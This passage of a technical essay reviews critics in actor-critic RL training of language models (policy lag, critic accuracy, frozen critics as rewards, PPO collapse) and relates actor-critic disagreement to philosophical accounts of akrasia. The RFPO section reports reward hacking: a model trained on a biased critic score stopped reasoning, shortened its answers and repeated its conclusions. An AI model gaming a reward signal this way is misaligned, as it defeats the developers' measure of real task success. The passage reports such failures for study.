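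To test this, Zhang and Zhang gave the workers a new copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model every N updates, with N ranging from 8 to 128. After 8,000 updates, GGPO's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was between 46.3 and 46.6 per cent at every value of N. GRPO stayed close to its initial 42.6 per cent up to N = 64, then fell to 39.0 at N = 128. Adding capped importance ratios raised that to 40.7. AGRO, which also aims to equalise R but does so by minimising its variance, scored 4.2 points lower at N = 128 than at N = 8.

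The results at N = 8 and N = 128 are averages of three runs, while those in between are from single runs. The results also depend on replacing the reference with the current model every 160 updates. With a fixed reference, GGPO reached only 33.0 per cent at N = 8.

Under GGPO, the gap between the old and new policies, measured by token probabilities, grew with N, but accuracy did not fall. Under GRPO the gap hardly changed, probably because clipping discouraged further movement. A large gap between two versions of the actor isn't necessarily harmful if the training objective can use the old data.

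### Why studies disagree about how much lag is harmful

The reported effects of policy lag range from slower learning at 8 updates to steady accuracy at 128. Some of the difference comes from how researchers count lag. Li and colleagues' figure of 8 is the maximum lag they allowed, whereas 128 is the number of updates between new copies of the policy, so the lag runs from 0 to 127 and averages 63.5.

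A count of updates doesn't measure how much the policy has changed. In Song and colleagues' experiments, training with S = 32 was stable at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ but collapsed at 10⁻⁷. Their threshold probably doesn't apply to other training set-ups. When Zhang and Zhang increased N sixteenfold while keeping GRPO's settings fixed, its final accuracy fell by only 3.6 points.

The studies also measured harm at different points in training. Li and colleagues found slower learning in the first 400 updates, while Zhang and Zhang compared models after 8,000 updates. A method can start slowly and still finish ahead, as GGPO did on one of its benchmarks.

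The two methods that correct the critic respond differently to lag. BRACE's score fell from 0.39 at a lag limit of 5 updates to 0.35 at 10 and about 0.30 at 15, then barely changed up to 50. COPC's accuracy was about the same at 8 and 64. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't establish which method tolerates lag better. A fair comparison would report how much the token probabilities had changed at each lag, along with the number of updates.

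## Measurements of critics trained alongside language models

Correcting for policy lag gives the critic better data, but how well it uses that data has to be tested separately. Researchers can do this by having the language model finish the same partial answer many times and comparing the model's success rate with the critic's prediction. In such tests on maths problems, the critic is poor at judging whether a step helped or hurt. In other tests, it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones well, especially once most of the answer is written.

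### What the critic predicts

When a language model is trained on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no discounting, the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the current model will reach the correct answer from there.

With λ = 1, the critic's target at every token is the final reward (0 or 1) of the one answer the model went on to write, rather than this probability. Over enough answers that continue from the same text, squared error is lowest when the critic predicts the true probability. But a long passage of reasoning almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from other answers.

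A state-value critic normally can't rank actions without a model of what each one leads to. Text generation is an exception because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. A token's action value therefore equals the state value of the extended text, and its advantage is the change in value from adding it. An experimenter could rank candidate tokens by running the critic on the text extended by each one, but PPO training runs the critic only on the text the model wrote.

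Researchers estimate the true value at a point in an answer by sampling many continuations from there. If 96 of 128 are correct, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.04.

### Judging individual steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2024) that PPO critics were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps. They replaced the critic's estimates with the success rates of extra continuations. This improves the value estimates but takes a lot of compute for long answers, since every point needs its own continuations.

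Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tracked the problem while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary PPO. At each of five checkpoints, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems. They sampled 128 continuations from nine points in every answer, spaced from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and checked whether the critic's value and the continuations' success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. The two agreed 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint, which is about chance, and 45.91 per cent at the last.

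In one answer, the model correctly worked out that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Across that claim, the success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's value rose by 0.036. With λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value just before the token. If the true value fell from 0.992 to 0, a perfect critic would give the start of the false claim an advantage of −0.992 and the text after it an advantage of 0, because the answer was already certain to fail. A critic whose value rose from 0.5 to 0.536 would give them −0.5 and −0.536, penalizing the later text slightly more than the mistake. At λ = 1, such errors only add noise to the actor's gradient, but at lower values of λ they can also bias it.

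The sign test compares points a tenth of an answer apart, which may be hundreds of tokens, so it doesn't measure the critic's accuracy on single tokens. Sampling noise can also reverse the apparent direction of a small change, which moves even a good critic's score towards 50 per cent. But noise doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a separate test with a fixed actor, a standard critic scored 50.51 per cent on all non-zero changes and only 51.19 per cent on changes larger than one standard error. The drop below 50 per cent during training is harder to interpret, because the set of measurable changes shrank from 2,765 to 1,991 as the model changed.

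The TPPO method redesigns the critic around the odds of success. If the chance of success is 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1. A token that is twice as common in answers that go on to succeed as in answers that go on to fail doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 0.67. Three such tokens raise it to 0.89. In logarithms these multiplications become additions, so TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability:

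V(sₜ) = σ(f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ))

where f is the network's output and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability.

With the same fixed actor, this critic scored 52.71 per cent on all non-zero changes and 53.94 per cent on the larger ones, still not far above chance. Yet training with it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent. Better judgement of steps may not explain all of that gain. Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the advantage agreed with a continuation-based reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often under TPPO than under PPO. But the reward is always 0 or 1, and TPPO's formula keeps the critic's values strictly between them, so the sign is automatically right wherever the reference advantage isn't zero. It is wrong only where the reference is zero, which happens when every continuation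 has the same outcome as the original answer. A standard critic can predict values below 0 or above 1. When given the same limit and loss function, a standard critic also beat ordinary PPO, though it did less well than TPPO.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the critic's values also move too little. In answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's value hardly changed. They call this value flattening and trace part of it to the loss function. If the critic gives the tokens of an answer the values v₁, v₂ and so on, with average v̄, and the final reward is R, then

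average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the values within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation. Suppose an answer turns out to be correct and the true values at three points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A critic that predicts them exactly has a loss of 0.31, while one that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25. With enough failed answers that passed through the same points, the true values would give the lower average loss, but the critic's training data rarely includes enough of them.

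Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all of their preceding text, so they produce very similar updates to the critic. This can bring their values closer together.

The same paper reproduced the effect in FrozenLake, a small maze game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal. In this game, the researchers could compare the critic's values directly with the true ones. As the maze grew, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. The training settings were the same for every maze size, so the larger mazes may simply have needed more training.

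Their remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three widely spaced points in each answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.60 to 45.57 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.50 to 50.51 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model reached only 36.59 per cent, so using fewer points doesn't help unless they are well placed. SP³O also reduced the critic's error in tracking changes within an answer by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at three points where it trains the critic, but the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

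Shan and colleagues (2026) propose a different repair in *Bringing Value Models Back*. Their generative critics arrive at a value by generating text, instead of computing a single number from the network's features as a standard critic does.

### Judging whole attempts

Critics do much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic with PPO for 800 steps, using 563,200 answers that an automatic checker had marked. They measured the critic's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The critic reached 0.94 on answers from an early version of the model and 0.96 on answers from a later one.

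A critic can score highly on this test without evaluating the reasoning. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent success rate. A critic that gives every answer to an easy problem 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same problem the same score.

*Unlocking the Critic* therefore also compares attempts at the same problem. On this comparison, the critic had an AUC of 0.837, while assuming that shorter answers are better gave 0.583. The critic's AUC was 0.746 among attempts that finished within the length limit. Cut-off attempts are usually wrong, so including them makes the comparison easier.

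The next table shows what the critic could predict from the first part of each answer.

| Tokens written | AUC across all problems | AUC within a problem | Share of score variance between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |

Early in an attempt, nearly all of the critic's information is about how hard the problem is. It can distinguish between attempts at the same problem only as more of the reasoning appears. At 4,096 tokens, it still ranked attempts well (0.844) when they hadn't yet reached an answer, so it doesn't rely only on the final answer. The figures comparing attempts at the same problem come from at most 46 problems.

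*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 35-billion-parameter model, the critic's value for a problem before any answer existed tracked the model's later success rate. The system combines this value with past results to favour problems that the model has about an even chance of solving.

### How both findings can hold

A critic's values can differ greatly between answers but change little within each one. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* examined a PPO run in which the critic's average value for an answer became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones during training, while the share of the variation in its values that lay within answers fell.

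A critic with near-random step judgements could still rank attempts at the same problem, possibly because it reacts late to mistakes. If the model makes a fatal mistake halfway through an answer, the critic may not react until later steps.

| | Before the mistake | Just after it | At 90% of the answer | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Critic's value | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

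The critic's score moves in the wrong direction at the only large change, but its final score correctly places the answer among the failures. The sign test in TPPO covers only the first 90 per cent of the answer, so it wouldn't count the last adjustment. The idea that the critic reacts late is still a guess, because the two studies used different critics and neither reports both measurements for the same critic.

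When the critic rates another next token slightly above the one the model writes, their disagreement is weak evidence that the model chose badly, because the critic's judgements of single steps are so close to chance. A large difference in value between two nearly complete attempts is much better evidence.

### Using the critic as the only reward

A critic that scores whole attempts well may be good enough to replace the checker. *Unlocking the Critic* tests this with RFPO, a method that freezes the critic and uses its score for the finished or cut-off answer as the only reward. This exposes the critic's errors, because training can push the model toward answers that the critic scores too highly.

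The frozen critic had a bias towards short answers. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (correlation −0.43). In an early run that used the critic's raw score as the reward, the model stopped reasoning and shortened its answers by 73 per cent within 100 steps. The gap between the critic's average score and the model's actual accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70, while accuracy on test problems fell by 17 percentage points.

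RFPO makes two corrections to the score v:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > 0.5215, otherwise 0

The term b estimates how much the score changes with length among answers with the same outcome. The researchers fitted b and the threshold on 512 marked answers, and the resulting rule agreed with the checker on 93.4 per cent of them. An answer that has passed the threshold earns nothing extra for a higher score. The table compares the rewards on AIME 2026, a competition of 30 problems on which the starting model scored 21.2 per cent.

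| Reward | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without length correction | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Score with length correction | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| RFPO, with correction and threshold | −2% to −7% | 25.7% | 21.2% |
| Checker's marks (PPO) | About 0 | 25.0% | 21.7% |

The RFPO row averages three runs. The best accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from repeated tests on the same few problems. The length-corrected score produced the highest peak accuracy and the worst final accuracy. By the end of that run, the conclusion appeared 68 times in the average answer, up from about twice at the start.

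In a separate evaluation on four benchmarks after 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1 per cent and PPO with the checker averaged 41.8. The starting model had already scored 40.0, so PPO gained only 1.8 points, which left little room for a difference between the two methods. The comparison does show that a frozen critic can be used for 300 steps of training without the collapse that its raw score caused. The method still depends on marked answers, because the critic had learned from more than half a million of them.

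Even with the threshold, the reward became less accurate as the model changed. After 300 steps, its acceptance rate was 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points higher than the checker's. The critic still ranked answers about as well as before, but the fixed threshold had become too lenient.

### Whether the critic causes instability

Many developers dropped the critic because PPO often failed when models wrote long answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) attributed these failures to the critic. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME fell to 5.6 per cent.

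They identified two causes. First, developers often start the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. Such a critic gives unfinished text a low value, so the value tends to rise as the model writes, whatever it writes. Early tokens get the most credit for these false improvements, which favours short answers. Second, the critic's targets are usually computed with λ = 0.95, so the final reward's weight shrinks by 5 per cent per token and is only about 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end.

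VC-PPO first trains the critic on answers from a fixed model, then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the actor. Pretraining the critic raised accuracy to 29.4 per cent, and adding the separate λ values raised it to 41.9 per cent. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8 per cent.

*Unlocking the Critic* instead attributes the instability to the size of the policy updates. It reviews 74 earlier training runs and counts a run as failed if the randomness of the model's choices fell or rose sharply. Of the 29 runs that made several updates on each batch, 23 failed. Of the 45 that made only one, 8 failed, but none of the 25 in this group that used 1,024 answers per batch did.

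This evidence is weaker than the VC-PPO comparison because the runs also differed in their starting models, length limits and rewards. The review left out runs shorter than 60 steps, and a run could count as stable even if its accuracy declined. The final training recipe also included 30 steps of training the critic alone and used λ = 1, both close to what Yuan and colleagues recommend. So the stable runs don't show that small updates would make up for a poorly prepared critic.

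The S3AC results make it unlikely that several updates per batch always cause failure. Shen and colleagues trained models of up to 397 billion parameters with a critic, making eight actor updates per batch. The largest model averaged 87.3 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 per cent for a version of GRPO. Their actor used a different objective from PPO's and extra safeguards against mismatched data, which may have made the repeated updates safer.

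They attribute the difficulty to how the critic starts. Few of a model's first answers are both long and correct, so they trained the critic on answers from several models of different strengths. They also found that the critic's new output layer produced much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Training systems commonly scale the whole gradient down to a maximum length of 1. If the output layer's gradient has length 100 and the rest has length 1, this scaling shrinks the rest to about 0.01. Raising the maximum to 10 leaves it at about 0.1.

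Removing the critic doesn't guarantee stability. When the 35-billion-parameter model wrote only one answer per problem, two methods without a critic improved at first and then got worse, while S3AC kept its gains. Critic preparation and update size both appear to cause instability. Varying them independently, with the same model and reward, would show how much each contributes.

### Using the critic after training

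Developers usually discard the critic after training, so the deployed model has no separate value estimate. Researchers who keep the critic can test whether it contains information that the model's choices don't reflect, much as others have done with frozen critics in robotics.

In *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!*, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the critic from PPO training and used it to guide a tree search. Before choosing each token, the system explored several continuations, scored the partial texts with the critic and focused its search on the promising ones. This produced better results than the PPO model's ordinary output on four tasks, including reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment. The search also beat choosing the best of several complete samples, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from generating more text.

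In *Value Augmented Sampling* (2024), Han, Shenfeld and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a separate value estimate to adjust its token probabilities. This can also improve the output, but the improvement doesn't show that PPO left information unused, because the model had never trained on those value estimates.

Critics may guide individual tokens better in tasks like Liu and colleagues' than in long mathematical arguments. A single word can make a sentence toxic, but the effect of a mathematical step may not be clear for thousands of tokens. In the RFPO measurements, the critic could barely rank attempts at the same problem after 256 tokens but ranked them well after 4,096. For long reasoning, a retained critic is therefore more likely to help by choosing among several nearly complete attempts than by choosing each token.

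## Whether the disagreement is a case of acting against one's own evaluation

A language model can't act against its critic's evaluation if its developers have discarded the critic. Other agents still have a critic while they act, and some take actions that it rates poorly. Philosophers call the human version of this conflict akrasia, or weakness of will. A person acts akratically when they freely and intentionally do one thing while judging that another available option is better. Philosophers disagree about how akrasia is possible, and a few have argued that it is impossible.

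In this debate, a person's "better judgment" is their verdict on which option is better overall. Ordinary trade-offs don't go against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Jimmy thinks dry cereal is healthier than chocolate mousse but chooses the mousse because he has decided that taste matters more. Joseph, by contrast, acts against his better judgment, because he does one thing although he is convinced that another is better all things considered.

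Some cases in which the actor chooses an action the critic rates lower resemble Jimmy's choice. For instance, an actor trained with an entropy bonus sometimes takes the action with the lower Q-value because its objective also rewards variety.

### Hare's argument that akrasia is impossible

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that nobody can act against a sincere judgment about what he ought to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the argument starts from the idea that such judgments exist to guide conduct. To do that, a judgment must answer the question "What shall I do?", and only a command to oneself can answer it. Someone who accepts "I ought to stop drinking" must therefore accept the command "Let me stop drinking". Sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out when the time comes, if one is physically and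 psychologically able.

On Hare's view, a person who keeps drinking while saying he ought to stop either can't stop or doesn't really judge that he ought to. Hare's example of inability was Medea, whom he considered powerless against her emotions. In other cases, he thought, people say "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that others would say they ought to.

On Hare's view, an actor that keeps going left while its critic rates right higher can't be acting against its own judgment. If it could have gone right, its behaviour shows that the critic's rating was never its judgment. Hare wasn't writing about machines, but his "inverted-commas" sense of value words, which reports other people's evaluations, suits a critic quite well, since the reward it predicts is usually a designer's measure of success.

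His conclusion is hard to reconcile with experience. J. L. Austin described being tempted by an ice-cream dessert that had one portion for each person at the table, and taking two. Unlike Medea, he acted calmly and without losing control, and there is no reason to assume that he was only paying lip service to the rule about taking one.

Hare thought the only alternative was to treat evaluations like any other description. Then, he said, failing to do what one thinks best would be no stranger than noticing the roundest stone nearby and picking up a different one. That comparison is a useful test for a critic. If the critic's value has no more influence on a choice than a stone's roundness, the agent can act against it without inner conflict.

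### Davidson's two kinds of judgment

Donald Davidson tried to keep the link between evaluation and action while allowing for akrasia. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), he defined an akratic action by three requirements. The agent does b intentionally, believes that an alternative, a, is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b. The difficulty is that three plausible principles appear to be inconsistent:

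1. If someone wants to do a more than b and believes himself free to do either, he will intentionally do a if he intentionally does either.
2. If someone judges that a would be better than b, he wants to do a more than b.
3. Akratic actions exist.

The first two claims seem to rule out the third. Davidson's solution is to distinguish two judgments. The judgment "in the light of all the reasons I have considered, a is better" is relative to those reasons, while the judgment "a is better" is unconditional, or all-out. The relative judgment doesn't logically imply the all-out one, just as a detective can think that the evidence so far points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect did it.

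Davidson's akratic agent makes the relative judgment in favour of a but not the all-out one. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson holds that the agent instead accepts the all-out judgment that b is better. All three principles can then be true, because the second applies only to all-out judgments. The agent doesn't contradict himself, but he is irrational because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

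Many philosophers think this leaves out the clearest cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine although he needs to be up early with a clear head. Sam tells a friend that it would be best not to drink, but that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have already concluded what is best, rather than to be waiting for more evidence.

One could try to map Davidson's scheme onto an actor-critic agent. The critic's Q would stand for the judgment based on all the reasons, the actor's choice for the all-out judgment, and a shortfall would be the gap between them. The analogy isn't Davidson's, and it is weakest at the step from the first judgment to the second. A person who follows the principle of continence takes that step when deciding what to do, but an actor normally selects its action without input from the critic, and only training connects the two.

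Over many updates, training brings the actor's choices closer to the critic's ranking, which is similar to what the principle requires. But each update comes after the action it is based on, and the updates stop when training ends.

### Watson on wanting and valuing

Davidson's second principle ties what people want to what they judge better. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that the two can differ because "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good in doing so. More commonly, a person places some value on what he desires, but desires it more strongly than that value warrants.

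The second pattern looks like the earlier two-action state, where the actor usually chooses left although the critic rates right higher. The strengths of the actor's preferences don't match the critic's ranking of the actions.

For Watson, though, the conflict depends on independent sources of motivation. Hunger makes people want to eat whether or not they judge it good, and the desire can persist after they have judged against it. An actor's preferences have no such independent source. They begin as arbitrary weights, which training then adjusts using the critic's estimates. An actor that still prefers left may have had too few updates.

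Watson also contrasts two views of reason. In the view he associates with Hume, people's desires determine how much each outcome is worth, and reason only calculates which action has the highest expected value. In the view he associates with Plato, reason itself determines what is valuable, and that judgment is a motive in its own right. Watson thinks there can be a problem about free action only if something like Plato's view is correct.

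A critic resembles reason in Hume's sense. The reward function determines what each outcome is worth, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. This comparison isn't Watson's either, but it gives a reason to doubt that a critic's estimate amounts to valuing anything. If the designer reversed the sign of the reward, the critic would learn completely different estimates by the same rule.

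### Holton on abandoned resolutions

Richard Holton questions whether weakness of will means acting against one's judgment. According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), he holds that in the central cases people fail to act on their intentions. Not every change of mind counts, because people often have good reason to revise a plan. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* gives his later, narrower definition, in which people are weak-willed when they unreasonably revise a resolution in response to the inclinations it was supposed to defeat. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand contrary inclinations.

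Someone who resolves in the afternoon to skip dessert but orders it at dinner because it looks delicious is weak-willed in Holton's sense, even if by then she has persuaded herself that dessert is the better choice. Someone who stays up late every evening while judging that she should go to bed earlier, but has never resolved to do so, is akratic but not weak-willed.

May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, tested how people use the term "weakness of will". They concluded that neither Holton's earlier view nor that of his critic Alfred Mele was quite right. They tentatively proposed that the ordinary concept has no single defining feature and that several factors affect whether people apply it. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, note that Holton became less confident that he had captured the ordinary notion.

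Holton's definition is even harder for an actor-critic agent to meet than Davidson's. A standard policy contains no plan that the agent could abandon. The older policy that generated the data in a distributed system isn't a resolution, because the agent didn't adopt it to resist later inclinations, so replacing it during training breaks no commitment. An agent with a memory could store a plan and later drop it, but that conflict would be between the plan and the actor's later choices, and it wouldn't require a critic.

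### Haas's competing decision systems

Julia Haas uses reinforcement learning to explain akrasia. Her *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) replaces philosophers' usual talk of desires with a theory of how brains make decisions, and she summarises it in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. She describes at least three partly independent systems. A hardwired system makes people automatically approach attractive things and withdraw from threatening ones. A habitual system learns from experience which actions pay off in which situations. A deliberative system represents the options and their consequences explicitly, often as a decision tree.

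Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its prediction will be. The system with the highest expected accuracy then determines the choice, even if another system predicts a higher value.

Haas applies this to Davidson's example of a man lying in bed who remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. Suppose the deliberative system assigns a value of 5 to staying in bed and 3 to brushing, with an expected accuracy of 0.7. The habitual system favours brushing, with an expected accuracy of 0.9 because the routine has worked so often. The habitual system takes control, so he brushes his teeth while the deliberative system still assigns a higher value to staying in bed. Haas assumes that a person's judgment depends on the deliberative system, and on that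 assumption the man acts against his own judgment.

Haas explains Austin's dessert differently. The sight of it triggers the hardwired system early in his deliberation, which removes the branch for refusing from his decision tree. He can still foresee the bad consequences of eating the dessert, but he no longer considers refusing it. It is debatable whether he judges at that moment that refusing would be better. Haas replies that what Austin is conscious of may differ from what his decision systems compute.

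The theory needs good evidence for separate systems. Haas cites experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food that the experimenters later made unpleasant. After moderate training the rats stopped pressing, as they would if they were considering the outcome, but after long training they carried on, apparently out of habit. The evidence in people is more disputed. The psychologist Agnes Moors, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, reports that five attempts to find habit learning in humans failed. She thinks most weak-willed behaviour reflects competition between two goals, such as health and relief from stress.

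Haas's dissertation, *Weakness of Will* (2014), places the actor and critic inside the habitual system, where the critic learns values and the actor uses them to select actions. It cites brain-imaging evidence that the ventral striatum serves as the critic and the dorsal striatum as the actor. But Haas attributes weakness of will to competition between complete decision systems, and she contrasts this theory with older ones based on conflict within a single system. So on her account a disagreement between actor and critic isn't weakness of will, although she doesn't present this as a conclusion about artificial agents.

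### Conditions for acting against an evaluation

These philosophers' accounts suggest the following conditions, though the list and its application to actors and critics are new.

1. The evaluation is the agent's own. Hare's inverted-commas cases fail this condition because the speaker only reports what other people think.
2. It compares the options open to the agent now. Davidson's definition requires a judgment that one available action would be better than another.
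3. It is present when the agent acts. Someone who changed her mind a minute ago no longer acts against her judgment.
4. It can guide the action. Otherwise it is like the observation about the roundest stone.
5. The action is intentional and the agent isn't compelled to do it.

The third condition may rule out many apparent cases of akrasia. Neil Levy, also writing for the Brains Blog, suggests that many of these cases are judgment shifts. An unexpected sign that a reward is available produces a prediction error in the brain, similar to a critic's TD error. The brain can reduce the error by revising the judgment that one shouldn't take the reward. The person then acts in line with her new judgment, although she sincerely held the old one earlier.

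An experimenter can wrongly conclude that an agent acted against its critic's evaluation if the critic's values changed between the action and the measurement. The later critic may assign the action a low value even though the critic in place at the time assigned it the highest. The experimenter therefore has to compare the action with the critic's values from the moment the agent acted.

The next table applies the first four conditions to cases from the earlier experiments and examples. It assumes an ordinary actor, which selects actions without consulting the critic.

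| Case | Evaluation is the agent's own | Compares present options | Present when the agent acts | Can guide the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor early in training, with a Q critic | Arguably | Yes | Stored but not consulted | Only later actions, through training |
| Actor stuck below its critic's highest peak | Arguably | Yes | Stored but not consulted | Not through the local slope, which is zero |
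| Actor following a critic that overestimates | Arguably | Yes, but inaccurately | Stored but not consulted | Only later actions, through training |
| CoinRun agent walking through the wall | Arguably | No, it rates states | Stored but not consulted | No, because training has ended |
| Actor trained on an older policy's data | Arguably, but it may describe the older policy | Only with a Q critic | Stored but not consulted | Only later actions, through training |
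| Language model without its former critic | No | No | No | No |

No row meets all four conditions. The actor that follows an overestimating critic doesn't even conflict with it, since it does what the critic rates highest. Similarly, a person who makes a bad investment because she overestimates its return is mistaken, but she isn't acting against her judgment.

The stuck actor comes closest to acting against its own evaluation. Its critic ranks the available actions, and the gap between the actor's choice and the critic's top-ranked action can remain however long training continues. But Davidson also requires the agent to believe that the better option is open to it, and nothing in the actor's output or its local gradient indicates that the critic rates another action higher. The actor is more like a person who never thinks of the better option than one who thinks of it and does something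 else.

Early in training, the actor is like a beginner at the piano who knows how a piece should sound but hits the wrong keys. She lacks the skill to do what she judges best, and even Hare allows that this can happen. The comparison overstates the actor's abilities, because the beginner can hear her mistake at once and try again.

The table leaves out intention because whether the agent acts intentionally is equally uncertain in every row. Davidson treats an intentional action as one done for a reason. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He reserves a more demanding kind for systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead, and he thinks we can reasonably call this kind acting for reasons. The actors in the table don't search ahead this way, so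 on his view they may be agents that don't act intentionally in Davidson's sense.

### Whether a critic's value is a judgment

The table lists the critic as meeting the first condition, although this is uncertain. One argument for this is that in many agents the critic is the only lasting estimate of better and worse. The reward scores a single step for the training procedure, and the actor's probabilities show what the agent tends to do. Only the critic assigns values to situations and actions in advance. Those values also shape the actor, so they influence the agent's behaviour far more than a stone's roundness would.

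A theory of desire also supports this side. Haas builds on Timothy Schroeder's proposal that to desire something is to represent it as a reward, in the reinforcement learning sense. If Schroeder is right, a system that learns from reward may have something like desires, and its critic estimates how well they will be satisfied. But the critic's output is then a forecast about desires, while akrasia requires a judgment about what to do. People can predict that an option will satisfy their desires and still judge that they shouldn't take it.

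A more specific objection is that, in the basic design, the critic's values depend on what the current actor will do later. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 2 and stop, or move on to the two-action state, where left is worth 1 and right is worth 3, with no discounting. If the actor would choose right with probability 0.2, moving on has a value of 1.4, so the critic rates the guaranteed reward higher.

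The best plan is to move on and then go right, for a total of 3. An actor that moves on has a shortfall of 0.6, even though it has taken the first step of that plan. The critic's ranking reverses once the probability of choosing right exceeds 0.5. Until then, the critic's values reflect the actor's likely later mistakes as if they were a fixed part of the environment.

People can judge this way too. Someone who expects to drop out of a course may judge it better not to enrol, even if enrolling and finishing would be best. Philosophers disagree about whether people should take their own future failings as given when deciding what to do. So the example doesn't rule out that a critic's value can be a judgment, but it does show that the highest-rated action may not belong to the best available plan. A critic trained to estimate the value of the best policy, as in Q-learning, would avoid this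 problem because it would assign moving on a value of 3.

The critic could also be wrong, in which case departing from it may not be a fault. Davidson considers akrasia irrational, but Nomy Arpaly and Alison McIntyre have argued that it can be rational. McIntyre discusses Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, and fails to do so. His judgment rests on a supposed property right and leaves out, among other things, his affection for Jim. Arpaly writes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief." She describes Emily, who always concludes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, although she is restless, unhappy and ill suited to the work. If Emily quits on impulse, she does what she has most reason to do.

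The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the traditional reply that Emily's reasoning still has a procedural defect, however good her decision turns out to be, because she reaches a conclusion about her reasons and then ignores it.

An offline actor that its designers keep close to the training data resembles Huckleberry Finn if it does better than it would by following the critic's evaluation. But the traditional criticism of acting against one's own evaluation doesn't apply to it, because its designers restricted it deliberately.

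### The dilemma about guidance

The fourth condition leads to a more general argument that actor-critic agents can't be akratic, meaning that they can't act against an evaluation that guides them. If the critic selects the action, the action can't go against the critic's evaluation. If the critic doesn't select the action, its evaluation isn't guiding the agent, so acting against it isn't akratic.

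The argument adapts the choice Hare presented between two views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as extremes. Either evaluation determines action and akrasia is impossible, or evaluation has no special connection with action and akrasia isn't puzzling. Neither Hare nor Davidson applied this choice to critics.

DQN illustrates the first extreme. Apart from random exploration, it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so its choices can't reveal a conflict with its values. Economic models of choice have the same limitation. Nora Heinzelmann explains on the Brains Blog that in the standard framework for studying delayed rewards, people by definition choose what they prefer and value most. The framework can describe someone who prefers a good night's sleep in the afternoon and dessert at dinner, but not someone who orders dessert while still valuing sleep more.

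Random exploration isn't akratic either, because akratic actions are intentional. When a DQN agent takes a lower-rated action because a random draw triggered exploration, it departs from its values in the way a person does when her hand twitches.

The PPO agent in CoinRun illustrates the second extreme, since its critic played no part in the choices it made during the test.

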